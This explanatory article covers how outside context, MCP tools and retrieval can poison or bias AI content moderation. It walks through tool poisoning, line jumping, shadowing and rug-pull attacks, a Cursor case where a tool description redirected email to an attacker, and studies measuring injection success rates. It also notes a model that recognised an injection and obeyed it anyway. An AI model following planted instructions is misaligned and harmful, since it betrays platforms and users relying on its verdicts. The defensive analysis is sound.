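# Poisoned and biased context in AI content moderation, and how its origin and reliability are checked

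## How an AI moderator receives outside information

A content moderator compares a post with an online platform's rules and decides whether to allow it, label it, restrict its reach, remove it or send it to a person for a closer look. Large platforms automate much of this work because of the volume of posts. Osprey, an open-source rules engine that the chat company Discord originally built, processes over 50 million events a day at services such as the social network Bluesky. That figure comes from *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, an announcement by ROOST, the nonprofit that now leads Osprey's development.

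A rules engine applies conditions that staff have written in advance. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a platform can instead supply the text of a policy and a post and ask for a verdict with reasons. Increasingly, platforms and researchers also supply material from elsewhere, such as earlier decisions, news reports, fact-checks and the account's history. This material can correct verdicts that the model would get wrong from the post alone. But anyone who can alter the material can alter the verdict, and the material can mislead the model even when nobody has tampered with it.

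### One stream of text

A model's context is everything it is given to read when it produces an answer. External context is the part that comes from outside the organisation running the model, or that outsiders can edit.

*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in language models, includes a moderation test that shows how short a context can be. The prompt begins with an instruction to act as a moderation assistant and recommend Remove, Review or Keep. It then gives a policy rubric that defines each verdict, a short post about an offhand comment at a public meeting, and a note that the post has received 12 reports. On a real platform, staff would write the instruction and rubric, a user would write the post, and other users would generate the report count.

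A human moderator can tell an employer's order from a sentence in a stranger's post, but the design of a language model doesn't guarantee that it can. Software turns the whole context, including the policy and the post, into a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token. Developers can mark where the policy ends and the post begins, and they can train the model to prioritize the platform's instructions. Both measures help, but the model can still mistake a post's text for an instruction because the markers and instructions are also tokens in that sequence.

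In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C wrote that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Developers can reliably prevent it by sending their own command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. David C sees no equivalent defence for language models and doubts that one will come.

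The same article gives the example of a system that scores job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application, and the model follows it. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads so that the model will follow them. The argument applies directly to moderation because it is based on how language models process text, and an AI moderator also reads documents written by people with an interest in the outcome.

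### The Model Context Protocol, step by step

Developers can connect a model to outside sources by hand. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in this area, reports that this approach led to every model provider needing its own connector for every data source. A tool protocol replaces those connectors with one shared format that AI applications use to find and use outside tools and data.

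The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the most prominent standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. Its July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard and lists business, finance, law and software development among the industries using it, but does not list moderation. The description below applies the general mechanics of MCP to a moderation system.

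The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the work among three kinds of program:

- The host is the AI application itself. In moderation this would be the platform's own system, which assembles the context, runs the model and acts on the verdict.
- A client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server. A host with five servers has five clients.
- An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. It may run on the platform's machines or on another company's.

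Servers can offer tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a search; resources, which are data to read, such as a policy document; and prompts, which are reusable templates for structuring a request. Tools matter most here because the model itself determines when to call them. A tool call goes through four steps.

1. **Listing.** The client sends the server a request for its tools. The server answers with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language of what the tool does and when to use it, and a formal statement of the inputs it accepts.
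2. **Loading.** The host combines the lists from all its servers into one registry and makes it available to the model. The tool descriptions are now part of the context.
3. **Calling.** When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the host intercepts the request and passes it through the right client to the server.
4. **Returning.** The server runs the tool and sends back a result, usually text. The host adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there, either to another call or to an answer.

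The server's operator therefore adds text to the context twice, first through the description, before anyone has searched for anything, and then through the result. A search server also relays text written by the publishers of the pages it finds. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), a study of data flows in MCP, lists this among the protocol's new failure modes: untrusted outside content can pass through a server's output and affect the model's later reasoning.

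The *Architecture* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and that the full history stays with the host. This limits what a server can learn but does much less to limit what it can influence, because the host gathers context from all its clients and the model reads it together. For example, a description from one server can appear beside a search result from another. Gaire and colleagues found that in many implementations context, metadata and instructions coexist without strong isolation.

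The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets servers attach annotations describing how a tool behaves, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the annotations hints and leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them. Names don't reliably identify a tool's source either, because tool names need to be unique only within a server. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the servers' own names are not guaranteed to differ.

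The set of tools may also change after the host has connected. A server can notify clients of a change, but the protocol does not guarantee that every notification arrives. The NSA warns that a server can often change its capabilities or its access to data after users have approved it, without needing new approval. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. That is reasonable for someone chatting with an assistant, but a system that handles millions of posts cannot ask a person before each search.

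### What the July 2026 specification changed

The protocol's maintainers released a major revision on 28 July 2026. Most of it concerns engineering at scale, but three changes affect how context reaches a model.

The first change is the removal of sessions. Earlier versions opened each connection with a handshake and could then keep track of a session. Now each request is independent, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). If a server needs to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished search, it returns a handle (a short string that identifies the stored state), which the model includes in its next call. Information that the model previously didn't see can therefore now appear as text in its context. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that anyone who can plant or read a handle through prompt injection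 holds a valid credential.

That is too strong as a general statement. The specification advises servers that authenticate callers to check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. The string alone is enough to use the handle only if the server does not authenticate callers or its developers ignore this advice. The advice is not binding, though, and Kale is right that the check now has to happen at each request.

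The second change affects tool lists, which now include a hint about how long a client may reuse them (five minutes in the documentation's example). A host that relies on its stored copy can keep using an old tool description for that long after the server corrects it. Servers also must no longer vary the list between connections, though they may still vary it with the caller's permissions. If the server follows these rules, a reviewer who connects with the same credentials as the moderation system should see the same tools at the same moment.

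The third tightens authorization, the process that determines which programs may connect to which servers. When a response names the authority that issued it, clients must now check that name, and they may not reuse one authority's credentials with another. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the changes as making existing trust relationships explicit without adding new concepts. The changes help a host avoid sending its credentials to the wrong place, but they don't verify that an article returned by a properly authorized search server is true.

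### From post to verdict

An automated moderation pipeline usually starts with rules and simple classifiers, which use few resources and settle the clear cases. The remaining cases go to slower methods that use more resources. ROOST advertises Osprey as dividing the work in much the same way, with automation for obvious cases and investigation for ambiguous ones. If the next stage is a language model, the host assembles its context, and the model may call tools before it produces a verdict, often with a reason. Other software then carries out the verdict, and the author of the post may be able to appeal.

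*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, covers two kinds of AI moderation system. In one, AI agents query outside databases or search the web to check suspected disinformation, and the system reaches a verdict itself. In the other, used at the review and appeals stage, the model summarises evidence and drafts a justification for a human moderator, who decides. Corrupted context affects the verdict directly in the automated system, whereas in the assisted system it affects what the moderator sees. The moderator has a chance to notice the corruption only by opening the original sources.

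Either kind of system may rely on retrieval, which means searching a collection or the web for passages and placing them in the model's context. The collection can be the platform's own. *Case as Judge* (November 2026) presents a moderation system called CaseLaw that finds past cases similar to the new post and combines their labels into a decision. Staff can change the policy quickly by revising the library of cases, without retraining a model. Anyone else who edits the library can also change verdicts.

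An account's history can matter as much as the post under review. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests AI agents on moderation tasks where this is the case. In one, a request for advice looks ordinary, but seven weeks of the user's comments reveal an active bankruptcy that makes the request harmful. An agent that looks only at the post gets this case wrong. In another, a user's posts across several forums look like spam but are legitimate promotion of an open-source project, so an agent that trusts the spam signal makes the wrong decision.

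These inputs differ a good deal in who can write to them.

| Input | Who writes it | Who else can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| The post | Its author | People whose words or images the author reuses |
| The policy | The platform's policy staff | Anyone with editing rights to the stored copy |
| Past cases | Moderators and earlier automated systems | Authors of the earlier posts; users who appealed |
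| Retrieved evidence | News outlets, fact-checkers, anyone who can publish a page | The search operator, who selects and ranks |
| Account signals | The account holder, through past behaviour | Users who file reports; other services that share data |
| Tool descriptions | The operator of the MCP server | Anyone who gains control of the server |

Only the policy comes from the platform alone, and then only if the platform protects the copy that the model reads.

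### An example: the town's water supply

Suppose a user posts that a town's water supply is contaminated and that residents should stop drinking it, on a platform that bans false claims about emergencies. The post breaks the policy if the water is safe, but removing a true warning could hurt people. An AI moderator cannot tell from the post's wording whether the claim is true, so it needs outside information.

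The platform's system lets the model consult the policy, a library of past cases, and a news and fact-check search that another company offers through an MCP server. The host has already listed that server's tools, so the search tool's description is in the context before the post arrives.

1. Several users report the post, and a rule sends it to the language model.
2. The host assembles the context: the platform's instructions, the policy, the post, the number of reports, some facts about the account and two past cases about false flood warnings.
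3. The model calls the search tool with the name of the town and the words "water contamination".
4. The server returns a notice from the water utility, reporting normal test results that morning, and a local newspaper's fact-check, which traces the rumour to an old photograph.
5. The host adds both to the context. The model finds that the claim is false and that the policy applies, and its verdict is to remove the post.

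In this version the water is safe, the sources are honest and the verdict is correct. The verdict still depends on text from at least five parties: the post's author, the platform, the utility, the newspaper and the search provider. Changing any one of those texts could change the verdict.

Poisoning means deliberately placing material in a moderator's context to change what the model concludes, such as an instruction hidden in a web page or a forged notice from a utility company. Context is biased when its selection, ranking, labelling or gaps push verdicts in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a search about a town might cover national newspapers but omit the local one.

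The defences are provenance, validation and filtering. Provenance is a record of where an item came from, who vouched for it and how it has changed. For the notice, this would mean evidence that the utility issued it and that nobody has edited it since. Validation checks that an item has the right form, comes from an acceptable source and is supported by other evidence, such as a matching statement from the health authority. Filtering detects suspicious context and removes, masks or flags it before the model relies on it, for instance by holding back a search result that contains instructions addressed to an AI.

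## What outside context adds to moderation decisions

A platform could protect itself from poisoned context by giving its moderator model only the post, but in the water-supply example, the model then couldn't tell from the wording whether the warning was true. In researchers' tests of several kinds of context, detailed policy text has the most consistent benefits, while past cases and surrounding conversation improve verdicts in some tests and make them worse in others.

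Many of these studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags). The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

### Policy text

Developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of posts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, without giving it the policy itself, so they have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models trained to work from a written policy instead, so a platform can change the rules by editing the text.

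In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested both models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose models OpenAI developed them from scored 32.5% and 32.1%. This comparison measures the benefit of training a model to apply policies, not the benefit of supplying one. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

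In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts and asked models to moderate them with different amounts of policy text. The shortest version only defined the labels, and longer ones added the principles behind the rules, the detailed rules and exceptions, or both. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did, so losing the detailed policy would mainly make these models flag too many harmless posts.

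With the full policy, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's deployed system. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts but caught only 12% of the violations. The annotators found violations in 2.7% of this sample, or about 27 posts, so a few different verdicts would noticeably change these scores.

Some models make poor use of a policy. Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built on scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

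More text doesn't always improve moderation decisions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts the best policy length at 400 to 600 tokens, based on early testing, and warns that each additional policy slightly lowers accuracy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models moderate reclaimed slurs, found that supplying definitions improved some judgments and worsened others. The models often restated the definition without reasoning about the social context. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that rules in a prompt are not stable enough on their own, partly because of prompt injection.

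### Retrieving the relevant part of a policy

When a policy is long, a system can retrieve only the passages relevant to a post. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) built a hate speech detector this way in *Classification is a RAG problem* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). The detector classifies posts by whether they violate the written policy, instead of whether they are hateful in general.

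The retrieval-based system scored an F1 of 0.988 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.996 when the researchers counted only its hate categories, so retrieval gave no advantage while the definition of hate stayed the same.

The researchers then added three groups to the policy's protected list: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). On new sentences about these groups, their system scored 0.972, while OpenAI's hate categories scored 0.923 and those of Google's Perspective service scored 0.143. The comparison favours the policy-based system because the researchers could not tell the other services about the new groups. Even so, OpenAI's default setting, which counts every kind of harm, came close at 0.968. All four researchers work for Contextual AI, the company behind the system.

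When the researchers removed furries from the list, the system correctly allowed 99% of the sentences about them, but its detection of hate against Trump voters, whom the policy still protected, fell from 94% to 86%. The researchers suspect that overlapping definitions in the policy caused the drop. Editing one line of a policy may therefore change verdicts on people that line doesn't mention.

The editor does not have to work for the platform. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announces ready-made policies that developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform that adopts one relies on an outside author for the most influential text in the model's context.

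### Libraries of past cases

A platform can also show a model examples of what it allows and what it removes. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe a system from Meta that does this in four steps:

1. An embedding model converts the new text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The system searches a library of safe examples and a library of unsafe ones, and retrieves the two nearest entries from each. An entry includes the text, its label and a short explanation.
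3. A language model, which Meta trained further for this task, reads the new text alongside the four examples.
4. The model produces one token as its answer. The probability it gives to "unsafe" serves as the risk score.

Chen and colleagues compared this system with the same language model trained without retrieval. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all possible cut-offs and has a perfect score of 1. Both systems scored 1.000 on ordinary text similar to the training data. Retrieval raised the average score from 0.908 to 0.938 across ordinary text and versions disguised with typos, swapped characters and similar changes.

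The benefit was larger on unfamiliar material. On a dataset called I2P++, the system scored 0.229 with its original library and 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 examples, without any retraining. Some of those examples came from the same dataset as the test, though the test texts were separate, so the result applies to a platform that already has good examples of a new problem. The researchers estimate that such an update takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. They tested prompts written for generative AI systems, so the figures apply to social media posts only by analogy.

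### Who controls the library

To test how closely the model follows its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and deleted the explanations. The model then labelled as unsafe 99.49% of the safe texts it had correctly cleared, but labelled as safe only 12.29% of the unsafe texts it had caught. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model, which they say has memorised unsafe content.

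Anyone with write access to the library can therefore change verdicts. In this system, they could mostly get harmless content blocked, and could do much less to get harmful content approved. However, reversing a whole library is an extreme change, and the experiment does not show what an attacker could achieve by planting a few false cases.

In CaseLaw, the system in *Case as Judge*, the library determines decisions even more directly. Each of the 16 nearest past cases counts as a vote if it is similar enough to the new post, and no language model reviews the result. The paper tests the system on posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, where most of the researchers work. A policy revision changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. After the researchers updated the library, CaseLaw's average precision across four risk levels was 82.9%, compared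 with 84.6% before the revision. Class-RAG's fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, even though it also uses an editable library.

CaseLaw's verdicts depend closely on its case labels, which makes it quick to update but also sensitive to bad entries. *Case as Judge* warns that many nearly identical cases can overwhelm a vote and amplify labelling errors. To change the verdict on a particular kind of post, someone would need to control only the cases nearest to it.

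### When similar cases mislead

Genuine cases can make verdicts worse too. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models ten previously moderated posts for each label, along with ten safe posts. The best model scored an F1 of 0.59 when the examples were the most typical posts for each label, almost the same as with the full written policy. Performance dropped sharply when the examples were instead the posts most similar to the one under review, because the models flagged too many posts, often as rude.

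The mix of examples may explain this. The similar posts had all received moderation labels, while the safe ones came from verified organisations' accounts and may have looked nothing like the post under review. Class-RAG instead retrieves equal numbers of closely matching safe and unsafe examples. The study did not test this explanation, but a platform can easily check it before deploying such a system.

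Lu, Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, found a small overall benefit from retrieving similar cases. Average F1 across categories rose from 52.9 to 54.7 on a 100-point scale, but the score for hate fell from 67.2 to 62.3. Training the model on labelled data raised the average to 61.6. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for retrieved examples over standard prompting with examples on hate speech that avoids openly hateful words. These results support retrieving past cases only after testing the method on each category of content.

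### Cultural and linguistic notes

A moderator who understands every word of a comment can still misread it without knowing its historical context. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, showed translated Korean comments to two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany. Both marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive. Korean annotators had judged the comment acceptable, since in Korea "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule.

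The researchers' system supplies this kind of background. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picks out expressions that need explaining, searches the web and writes a factual note. Three copies of GPT-4o then judge the comment using the note. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, three people from outside Korea read the same note and decide by majority.

On 171 Korean comments, the system was right 78% of the time, against 71% for GPT-4o alone. That difference combines the effects of the notes, voting and human review. The researchers tested the notes separately on only 12 comments. With the notes, human accuracy rose from 22% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 67% to 92%. The people judged the same comments twice, first without notes and then with them, so the second reading may account for some of their improvement.

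The full system did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone (75% against 78%) on comments where the verdict depends on cultural facts, which is where notes should help most. The category has 61 comments, so the difference is about two verdicts.

The three models agreed on the wrong verdict for 31 comments, and no person reviewed those. Poisoned context could cause the same kind of error, because all three models read the same note and one misleading web page could sway them together. If a case did reach human reviewers, they would see that note too. The risk may be greatest in languages with few moderators, where web coverage can also be thin.

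### Conversation and knowledge of the world

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) notes that the same chat message can be harmless or part of grooming, depending on the conversation around it. The researchers therefore examined messages in blocks of 50 lines. They avoided longer blocks partly because language models tend to underuse information in the middle of long texts.

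Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) give an early measurement of the benefit in *Watch Your Language*. They took 4,131 replies that GPT-3.5 had misjudged when applying the rules of Reddit communities, and ran the model again with the parent comment included. This corrected 35% of the errors, including 40% of the wrongly flagged comments but only 6% of the missed violations.

The figure is now mainly of historical interest. The model is long out of date, and the researchers reran only comments that it had already misjudged, so they could count the errors that context corrected but not how often context might have made a correct verdict wrong.

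Later work suggests that the second number matters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares how people and language models judge replies with and without the parent comment. People who could see the parent were 3.36 times as likely to call a reply toxic when the parent was toxic as when it was not. Without the parent, the ratio was 2.48. For language models, seeing the parent lowered the ratio, from 1.46 to 1.24 for Anthropic's Haiku and from 1.70 to 0.98 for Alibaba's Qwen.

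Part of the reason is a contrast effect, in which a toxic reply looks milder next to a toxic parent comment. With the parent visible, Qwen flagged 27% of toxic replies to civil comments but only 17% of toxic replies to toxic ones. Haiku flagged 73% and 69%, respectively. A moderation model with this tendency would be more lenient in a hostile argument, where a platform may need moderation most.

Other results are mixed. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025) reports that adding users' posting history, forum rules and article titles to prompts did not significantly improve the performance of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another old model. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds that generic context often had no effect or a negative one. Studies that added material tied to the post,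 such as earlier replies and article titles, reported F1 gains of 2 to 6 points.

There is less evidence on world knowledge. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched moderators' decisions only 38% of the time in r/askscience, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions, while guessing would have achieved 50%. They suggest that such decisions require outside knowledge that their prompts didn't include, but they didn't test whether adding it would help. Majumdar and colleagues also left out conversation threads, linked pages and sources for fact-checking. The case for letting a moderator model search for news about a town's water therefore rests mainly on logic. If the post doesn't contain the answer and the event is newer than the model's training data, the model needs another source.

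### Tool protocols in live moderation

OpenAI reports that its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, uses policy text supplied at decision time in live systems. The tool checks images and videos as OpenAI's systems generate them, and reviews model outputs in areas such as biology and self-harm. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. Safety Reasoner moderates AI output under OpenAI's own policies, so its setting differs from that of a social network that consults outside sources.

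Majumdar and colleagues report that in Bluesky's live system, classifiers from an outside company, Hive, assign labels such as nudity and self-harm, while human moderators assign labels such as threats and intolerance. Neither their description nor OpenAI's account of Safety Reasoner mentions MCP or any other tool protocol. OpenAI's user guide explains to developers how Osprey could call gpt-oss-safeguard for ambiguous cases, but it is not evidence that a platform has deployed the two together.

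The experiments with case libraries, retrieved policies and web-based notes don't report using MCP either, so attack rates measured on MCP agents can't be used as estimates for today's moderation systems. But the exposure exists without MCP too, because a library or search service that developers connect by hand also puts its text into the model's context.

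## Instructions planted in tools and retrieved text

Text that a moderation system retrieves for information can also contain instructions to the model. An attack that uses such text is called indirect prompt injection, as in the earlier example of a CV with a hidden instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker instructs the model directly, for instance by typing into a chatbot. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, credit Kai Greshake and colleagues with formalising the indirect attack in 2023. Greshake's team showed that outside data that an application retrieves can override its developers' instructions.

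Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection through a tool's description or other metadata. Invariant Labs, which develops security software for AI agents, introduced the term in its *MCP Security Notification* in April 2025.

### Where an instruction can hide

An attacker can reach a moderator model through four MCP carriers, which differ in who can write to them and how many verdicts a single change could affect.

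| Carrier | Who can write it | When the model reads it | Verdicts within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The operator of the MCP server | As soon as the host loads the tool list | Every case, while the description stays loaded |
| Parameter description, which explains one input of a tool, such as a search term | The operator of the MCP server | With the tool list; it matters most when the model fills in that input | Mainly cases in which the model uses the tool |
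| Tool result | The server's operator, or the author of a page the server returns | After a call | Cases whose searches return that text |
| Reviewed content | The author of the post or advertisement | When the host assembles the context | That item, and any others the model judges alongside it |

Anyone with an account can put an instruction in a post, but to poison a tool description, an attacker needs control of a server that the platform has connected to. One edit to the description could then affect thousands of verdicts. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% showed tool poisoning.

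The content under review is the one carrier of planted instructions that a platform can't remove, because the moderator has to read it. The platform can disconnect a search tool or do without a case library.

### Acting without a call

A poisoned tool can influence a model that never uses it, because the host loads every tool's description before the model chooses between them. The security firm Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" and points out in *Jumping the line* that MCP's main safeguard, the user's consent to each tool call, comes after the description is already in the context.

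Invariant Labs tested this on Cursor, a programming assistant. The researchers connected it to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about where emails had to go. When the user asked Cursor to email a named person, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead. The user had not asked for any addition, and Cursor's messages did not mention the change of recipient.

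The experiment also shows how one server's text can affect another server's tools, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. Trail of Bits explains that the malicious server needs no connection to the trusted one, because the model reads both servers' descriptions and carries out the malicious server's instruction.

In moderation, an attacker may not need a tool call to change a verdict. The verdict is the model's answer, so an instruction in a tool description could alter it while the log of tool calls looked normal.

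### Changing after approval

Invariant Labs uses the term "rug pull" for a server changing a tool's description after staff have approved it. The company compares this to a known problem with shared software packages, where an attacker publishes a harmless version and modifies it once people rely on it. A host can detect the change by comparing each new description with a stored copy of the approved one.

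The caching rule in MCP's July 2026 revision doesn't solve this problem. A host that refreshes its tool list every five minutes will load a malicious change as quickly as a correction.

Approval may also fail if staff can't see what they are approving. In another of Invariant Labs' tests, Cursor asked the user to confirm a call but hid most of the data it would send, including a private key. Huang and colleagues found that the approval windows of Claude Desktop and Cline, another programming assistant, display every input, but users have to scroll sideways to read long ones.

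### The water-supply post with a planted instruction

Suppose the platform in the water-supply example also uses a translation tool from another company's MCP server. Staff read the tool's description in spring and approved it. Since then, an attacker has gained control of the server and added an instruction to the description for the model to treat warnings about this town's water as already verified.

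1. The host refreshes its tool list and loads the new description beside that of the news search.
2. The false warning arrives. It is in English, so the model has no reason to call the translation tool.
3. The model calls the news search and receives the same honest evidence as before: the utility's normal test results and the newspaper's fact-check.
4. If the model follows the planted sentence, it disregards both and allows the post.

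The log would show a single call to a legitimate server, which returned accurate results. A reviewer could see that the verdict doesn't fit the evidence, but would have to read the description of a tool that was never called to find out why.

The same sentence on a web page would matter only when the search returned that page. An attacker could also plant the opposite instruction, to treat all such warnings as hoaxes. If the water were then contaminated, the platform might remove a true warning.

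No published experiment measures how often this attack would work on a moderation system. The large studies of tool poisoning tested general AI agents.

### An early measurement: MCPTox

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of tool poisoning. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless user request with a poisoned tool. The poisoned tool's description included an instruction to do something the user didn't want, such as read a private key. The model could do this only by using one of the server's legitimate tools.

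Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid outputs on average, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the call the attacker wanted, whether or not any harm followed. The researchers excluded malformed outputs and counted it as a failure when the model called the poisoned tool itself, since the attack was then no longer stealthy. This happened in 18.9% of the failures, so the success rate understates how often the tool's description changed what the model did.

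The models were quite vulnerable, but they date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. Some of the comparisons between attacks are more likely to still hold. The most effective type, at 46.7%, kept the user's requested action but changed one detail, such as an email's recipient. The equivalent in moderation might be a changed search term, which would be hard to notice in a log.

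The success rate also depends heavily on where the instructions are planted, so a rate measured for one location is a poor guide to another. Wang and colleagues took instructions that an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. On one model, the moved instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. The researchers suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one entry in a long list.

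### The 2026 measurement across frameworks and models

Wang and colleagues recorded what models tried to do. Shaikh and Montaruli, researchers at the software company Dynatrace, also ran the tools and checked what happened. They tried different frameworks, the software libraries developers use to connect a model to its tools, to see whether any offered protection.

They combined 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 trials. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, which served as a baseline without a framework. Each trial worked as follows:

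1. The framework connected to a legitimate server, which offered five tools for handling files and web requests, and to a malicious server with a poisoned tool.
2. The researchers placed a secret in a folder that the model could read.
3. They gave the model a harmless task.
4. Their software recorded every tool call, while a separate server, standing in for the attacker's, logged any request it received.

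The attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid trials, an overall rate of 22.9%. This excludes 237 trials that ended in errors and 268 that the researchers skipped, mostly because some frameworks didn't support GPT-5.5. The rate would be 22.4% if every error counted as a failure and 24.9% if every error counted as a success.

A success could mean anything from a suspicious tool call to a proven theft. Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the successes by the strength of the evidence:

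| What the evidence confirms | Trials | Share of successes | Share of valid trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model made a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request also reached the attacker's server, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The share of proven thefts is low partly because of how the test was designed. In 1,067 of the 1,371 trials in the top row, the model called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but was built not to send anything onward. A real attacker's tool could have passed the data on. In another 290 trials, the model read a planted file, which involves no network traffic.

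The results appear stable. A second full run changed the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

#### Differences between models

The choice of model had the largest effect on success rates, which ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465 valid trials) to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro (245 of 493).

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
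|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Large 3, 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
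| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B is especially relevant because OpenAI developed the larger gpt-oss-safeguard moderation model from it. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test the moderation version, and its extra training could have made it more or less resistant.

A model's comments about an attack do not reliably predict what it will do. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but followed the instruction anyway. A platform that monitors its AI moderator's written reasoning for such warnings would still need to check the verdict.

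#### Differences between frameworks

Nine of the 12 frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to deliberate defences. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not allow two tools to share a name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code, which the researchers think bypasses some of the model's safety training.

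Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none of the frameworks checked a description before passing it to the model. The vendors they notified said such checks were not their responsibility. A simple scanner the researchers wrote caught fewer than half of the scenarios.

Huang and colleagues conclude instead that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tested seven finished applications and found that five didn't screen tool descriptions. However, six of the seven used the same model, so the experiment can't compare the effects of changing the client and changing the model. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both, and their setting is closer to a platform building its own moderation system.

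The framework can still matter for a particular model. Across the nine similar frameworks, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points, while the median variation per model was 10.2 points. A platform therefore needs to test the combination of model and framework it plans to use.

#### Differences between attacks

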